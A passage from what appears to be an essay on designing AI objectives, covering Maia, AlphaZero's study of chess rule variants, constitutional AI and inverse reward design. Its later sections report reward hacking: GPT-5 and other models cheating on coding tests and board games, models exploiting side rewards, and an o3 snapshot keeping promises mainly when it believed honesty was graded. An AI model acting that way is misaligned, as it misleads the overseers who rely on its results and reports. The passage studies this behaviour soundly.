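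Maia also predicts people's mistakes better than Leela does. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia shares a human preference for captures and checks over quieter moves. This preference is useful in a practice partner, but a teacher should help pupils overcome it. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move.

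Maia is trained to predict the moves human players make. If 60% of players at some level find the right move in a position and 40% blunder, a program that always plays the most likely move will find the right one every time. If many positions are like this, the program will play better than the people it imitates. Maia's objective suits practice games better than Stockfish's, but prediction accuracy is still a proxy for being a good opponent.

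### Changing the rules of chess

Designers can also leave winning as the objective and change the rules of the game. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind did this for chess with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). Professional chess has many draws, and some games end while the players are still following moves they prepared at home. The researchers changed one rule at a time, trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine variants, and had it play thousands of games against itself.

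The table compares some of the variants. White's score comes from games with one minute per move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. The last column gives the estimated number of plausible sequences for the first ten moves by each side, relative to ordinary chess.

| Rule | Fewer draws than ordinary chess | White's average score | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | – | 50.8% | 1 |
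| No castling | Yes | 51.3% | 0.4 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | Yes | 51.1% | 1.5 |
| Pawns may always move two squares (Torpedo) | Yes | 54.0% | 0.5 |
| Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank (Semi-torpedo) | Yes | 50.9% | 21 |
| Pawns move only one square | No | 50.3% | 32,000 |

No single measure is enough to identify the best chess variant. Torpedo chess produces fewer draws but gives White a larger advantage. Restricting pawns to one square per move allows far more openings, but that variant has some of the most draws. Semi-torpedo does well on all three measures. A variant could do so and still be dull, which is partly why Tomašev and colleagues also relied on Kramnik's judgement of the games.

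AlphaZero's play is an imperfect guide to human play, and the researchers say their predictions would need testing by people. There was already a little evidence from human games of no-castling chess. In the variant's first tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner.

AlphaZero's aims stayed the same when the rules changed. It had no reward for winning quickly, and in the variant that lets players capture their own pieces, it occasionally took its own queen when it was already winning. Like AlphaGo's wasted points, the lost queen did not change the result.

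### Training on written principles

Language models let developers describe an aim in words instead of a formula. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons train a reward model. OpenAI also uses a written description of desired behaviour in training.

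A principle can refer to things that nobody knows how to measure, such as what a user is really trying to achieve. It can also specify what to do when two aims conflict. Such instructions seem to help, at least when they are in the prompt. GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on simpler coding problems with contradictory tests when its prompt included instructions for handling the conflict.

During training, however, something still has to turn the principles into a reward, and the model can learn to exploit that step. This happened with the written criteria in Yang and colleagues' experiment, although leaving out criteria at random helped somewhat. When Li and colleagues tried this technique with a reward for correctness and side rewards for brevity and negative answers, the models still exploited both side rewards and became much less accurate.

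The evidence from finished models is mixed. In *CheatBench*'s board games, the two Claude models almost never cheated, as one would hope of models trained on principles. But OpenAI's two models cheated more often, one of them in most of its games, and Cursor's auditor caught an earlier Claude model looking up known solutions to coding problems. These models differ in many other ways, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the principles, but they do show that written principles are not enough to prevent cheating.

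### Layered aims or a longer objective

Maya spares a newcomer at her board game because her other reasons for playing can override her wish to win. A program that maximises a weighted sum could include a term for the newcomer's enjoyment, and it would then sometimes forgo a win. But it would trade wins for enjoyment at a rate somebody had fixed in advance, and it would exploit any flaw in how they measured enjoyment. The rule that worked best for Li and colleagues would suit Maya even less, because with winning as the main aim, it would count good company only in the games she won.

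A quantiliser that ranked moves by the chance of winning would probably be less merciful than an ordinary player, because moves that spare an opponent lower that chance and would rarely rank in the top 10%. A version of Maia trained on friendly games might spare newcomers if the people in those games usually did. It would be copying the result of those people's wider aims, and might also spare newcomers in a tournament unless its training data distinguished the two settings.

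In inverse reward design, a robot treats its stated goal as a guide to what its designers want, which gives it a reason to stop or ask when the goal may no longer apply. But the designers fix the list of purposes it can consider. By contrast, when Nguyen found that climbing ever harder routes made him miserable, he discovered a way of climbing that he valued more. One could reply that he merely learned about preferences he already had, in which case the robot differs from him mainly in that it can consider fewer possibilities.

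In the chess study, AlphaZero tried only to win under whatever rules it had, while Kramnik and the researchers considered whether the games were worth playing. This division of labour resembles Nguyen's inner and outer player. The program does not need layered aims, but people must examine the results and be free to change the rules.

A language model trained on principles might hold both layers itself, since it can describe the purpose of a task and reason about whether an action serves it. We cannot tell from its cheating rate whether the purpose guides its actions or whether it has learned which actions earn reward. Højmark and colleagues' method tests this more directly. The late snapshot of o3, which had no safety training, usually kept its promises only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If a principle of honesty limited a model's pursuit of reward, its behaviour should depend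 much less on that belief.
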